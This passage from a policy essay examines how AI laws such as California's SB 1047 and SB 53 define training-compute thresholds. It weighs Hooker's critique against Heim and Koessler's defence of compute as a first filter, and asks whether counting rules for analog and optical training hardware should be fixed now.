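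The final version of SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency adopt such a rule. From 2027, the bill would have covered a model if its training used "a quantity of computing power" set by the agency and met the cost test. This provision omitted the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The agency would have had to consider technological developments and similar federal thresholds, and a new board would have had to approve its regulations. The agency could plausibly have defined a unit that covered analog work, although the legislators probably expected it to change only the number.

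Andreessen Horowitz, writing about an earlier version of the bill, complained that this power gave "unchecked discretion" to extend the law to more start-ups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the discretion tightly constrained, and noted that only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he questioned whether a law should rely on cost and the number of computations at all, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later, he signed SB 53, which still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

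### Whether to count operations at all

In 2024, Hooker made the fuller case against operation counts, objecting that the laws leave loopholes for number formats and do not specify how to treat models that use only some of their weights at a time, or pre-training that a developer splits into parts. These gaps invite manipulation, since a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to game it. The same argument applies to analog training, because a developer could halve its count by changing the hardware without changing the model much.

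Hooker proposes ranking each year's models on an index of several measures, which could include compute, and auditing the top 5 to 10%. For example, if an index averages three benchmark percentiles and one compute percentile, a hybrid model that scores 95 on each benchmark and 92 on compute averages 94.25. If leaving out its optical operations lowers the compute score to 84, the average falls only to 92.25, so the error matters much less than it would under a threshold on compute alone.

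But benchmark scores exist only after training, and a ranking also requires data on other developers' models. This is the main reason Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter. They accept that capabilities and "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, track risk more closely. But both are harder to measure, and a filter has to work early. A first filter can also tolerate some errors, because further evaluation follows. Replying directly to Hooker's essay, they say it raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and misrepresents some of the rules.

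That is a good answer to the charge that compute is a crude measure of risk. It works less well for analog training under the literal reading, because evading the threshold no longer means accepting a much weaker model, as it usually does. With optical hardware, the counted compute could fall by half while the model's capabilities stayed nearly the same. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore depends on counting the optical work, which their own broad definition of training compute would do.

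Heim and Koessler also thought in 2024 that the exact counting method was "not critical", because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, leaving out the optical half of a hybrid run would undercount its compute by a factor of two and delay coverage by about six months. If analog hardware did 89% of the work, leaving it out would undercount by a factor of nine and delay coverage by about 19 months. The argument assumes that developers keep training larger models. A developer that deliberately stayed just below the threshold could remain outside the law indefinitely.

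Later work has moved toward more exact rules. Erben and colleagues (2025), including Heim, cover counting methods in much more detail. Casper and colleagues (2025) accept Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute but agree with Hooker that vague definitions create loopholes. So people who disagree about thresholds can agree that laws should define the count better.

### Waiting or fixing the wording now

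The best reason to wait is that nobody appears to be training large models on analog hardware. The biggest developers would also have trouble getting under a threshold by moving work to it, as the earlier arithmetic for a frontier run showed.

A rule written now might also suit the wrong hardware. Legislators could define how to count matrix products, but the first successful physical computers might learn by settling instead. Broad wording carries its own risk. In SB 1047, a broad clause meant to cover future models alarmed companies that the bill's author did not want to regulate.

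Thresholds can become relevant quickly. Hooker observed in 2024 that no deployed model met the US criterion of 10^26 operations. One outside estimate for a frontier training run is now 13 times that figure. Adopting new hardware will probably take longer than buying more existing chips, but changing a law is also slow.

Writing the rule early would also be fairer to developers. A company deciding whether to build optical training machines could find out how regulators would count the machines' operations. If the rule came later, the company might already have spent heavily on the assumption that those operations did not count, which would give it a strong reason to oppose the rule that few companies have today.

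The case for acting early is stronger for matrix products than for other physical processes, because the convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations already exists. Writing it into law or guidance would also close the integer loophole. Where the law counts operations used to generate synthetic data, the convention would cover generation on analog chips, which could happen well before anyone trains a large model on them. Settling circuits have no accepted counting method, so legislators would lose little by waiting for experiments with more than a few dozen physical elements.
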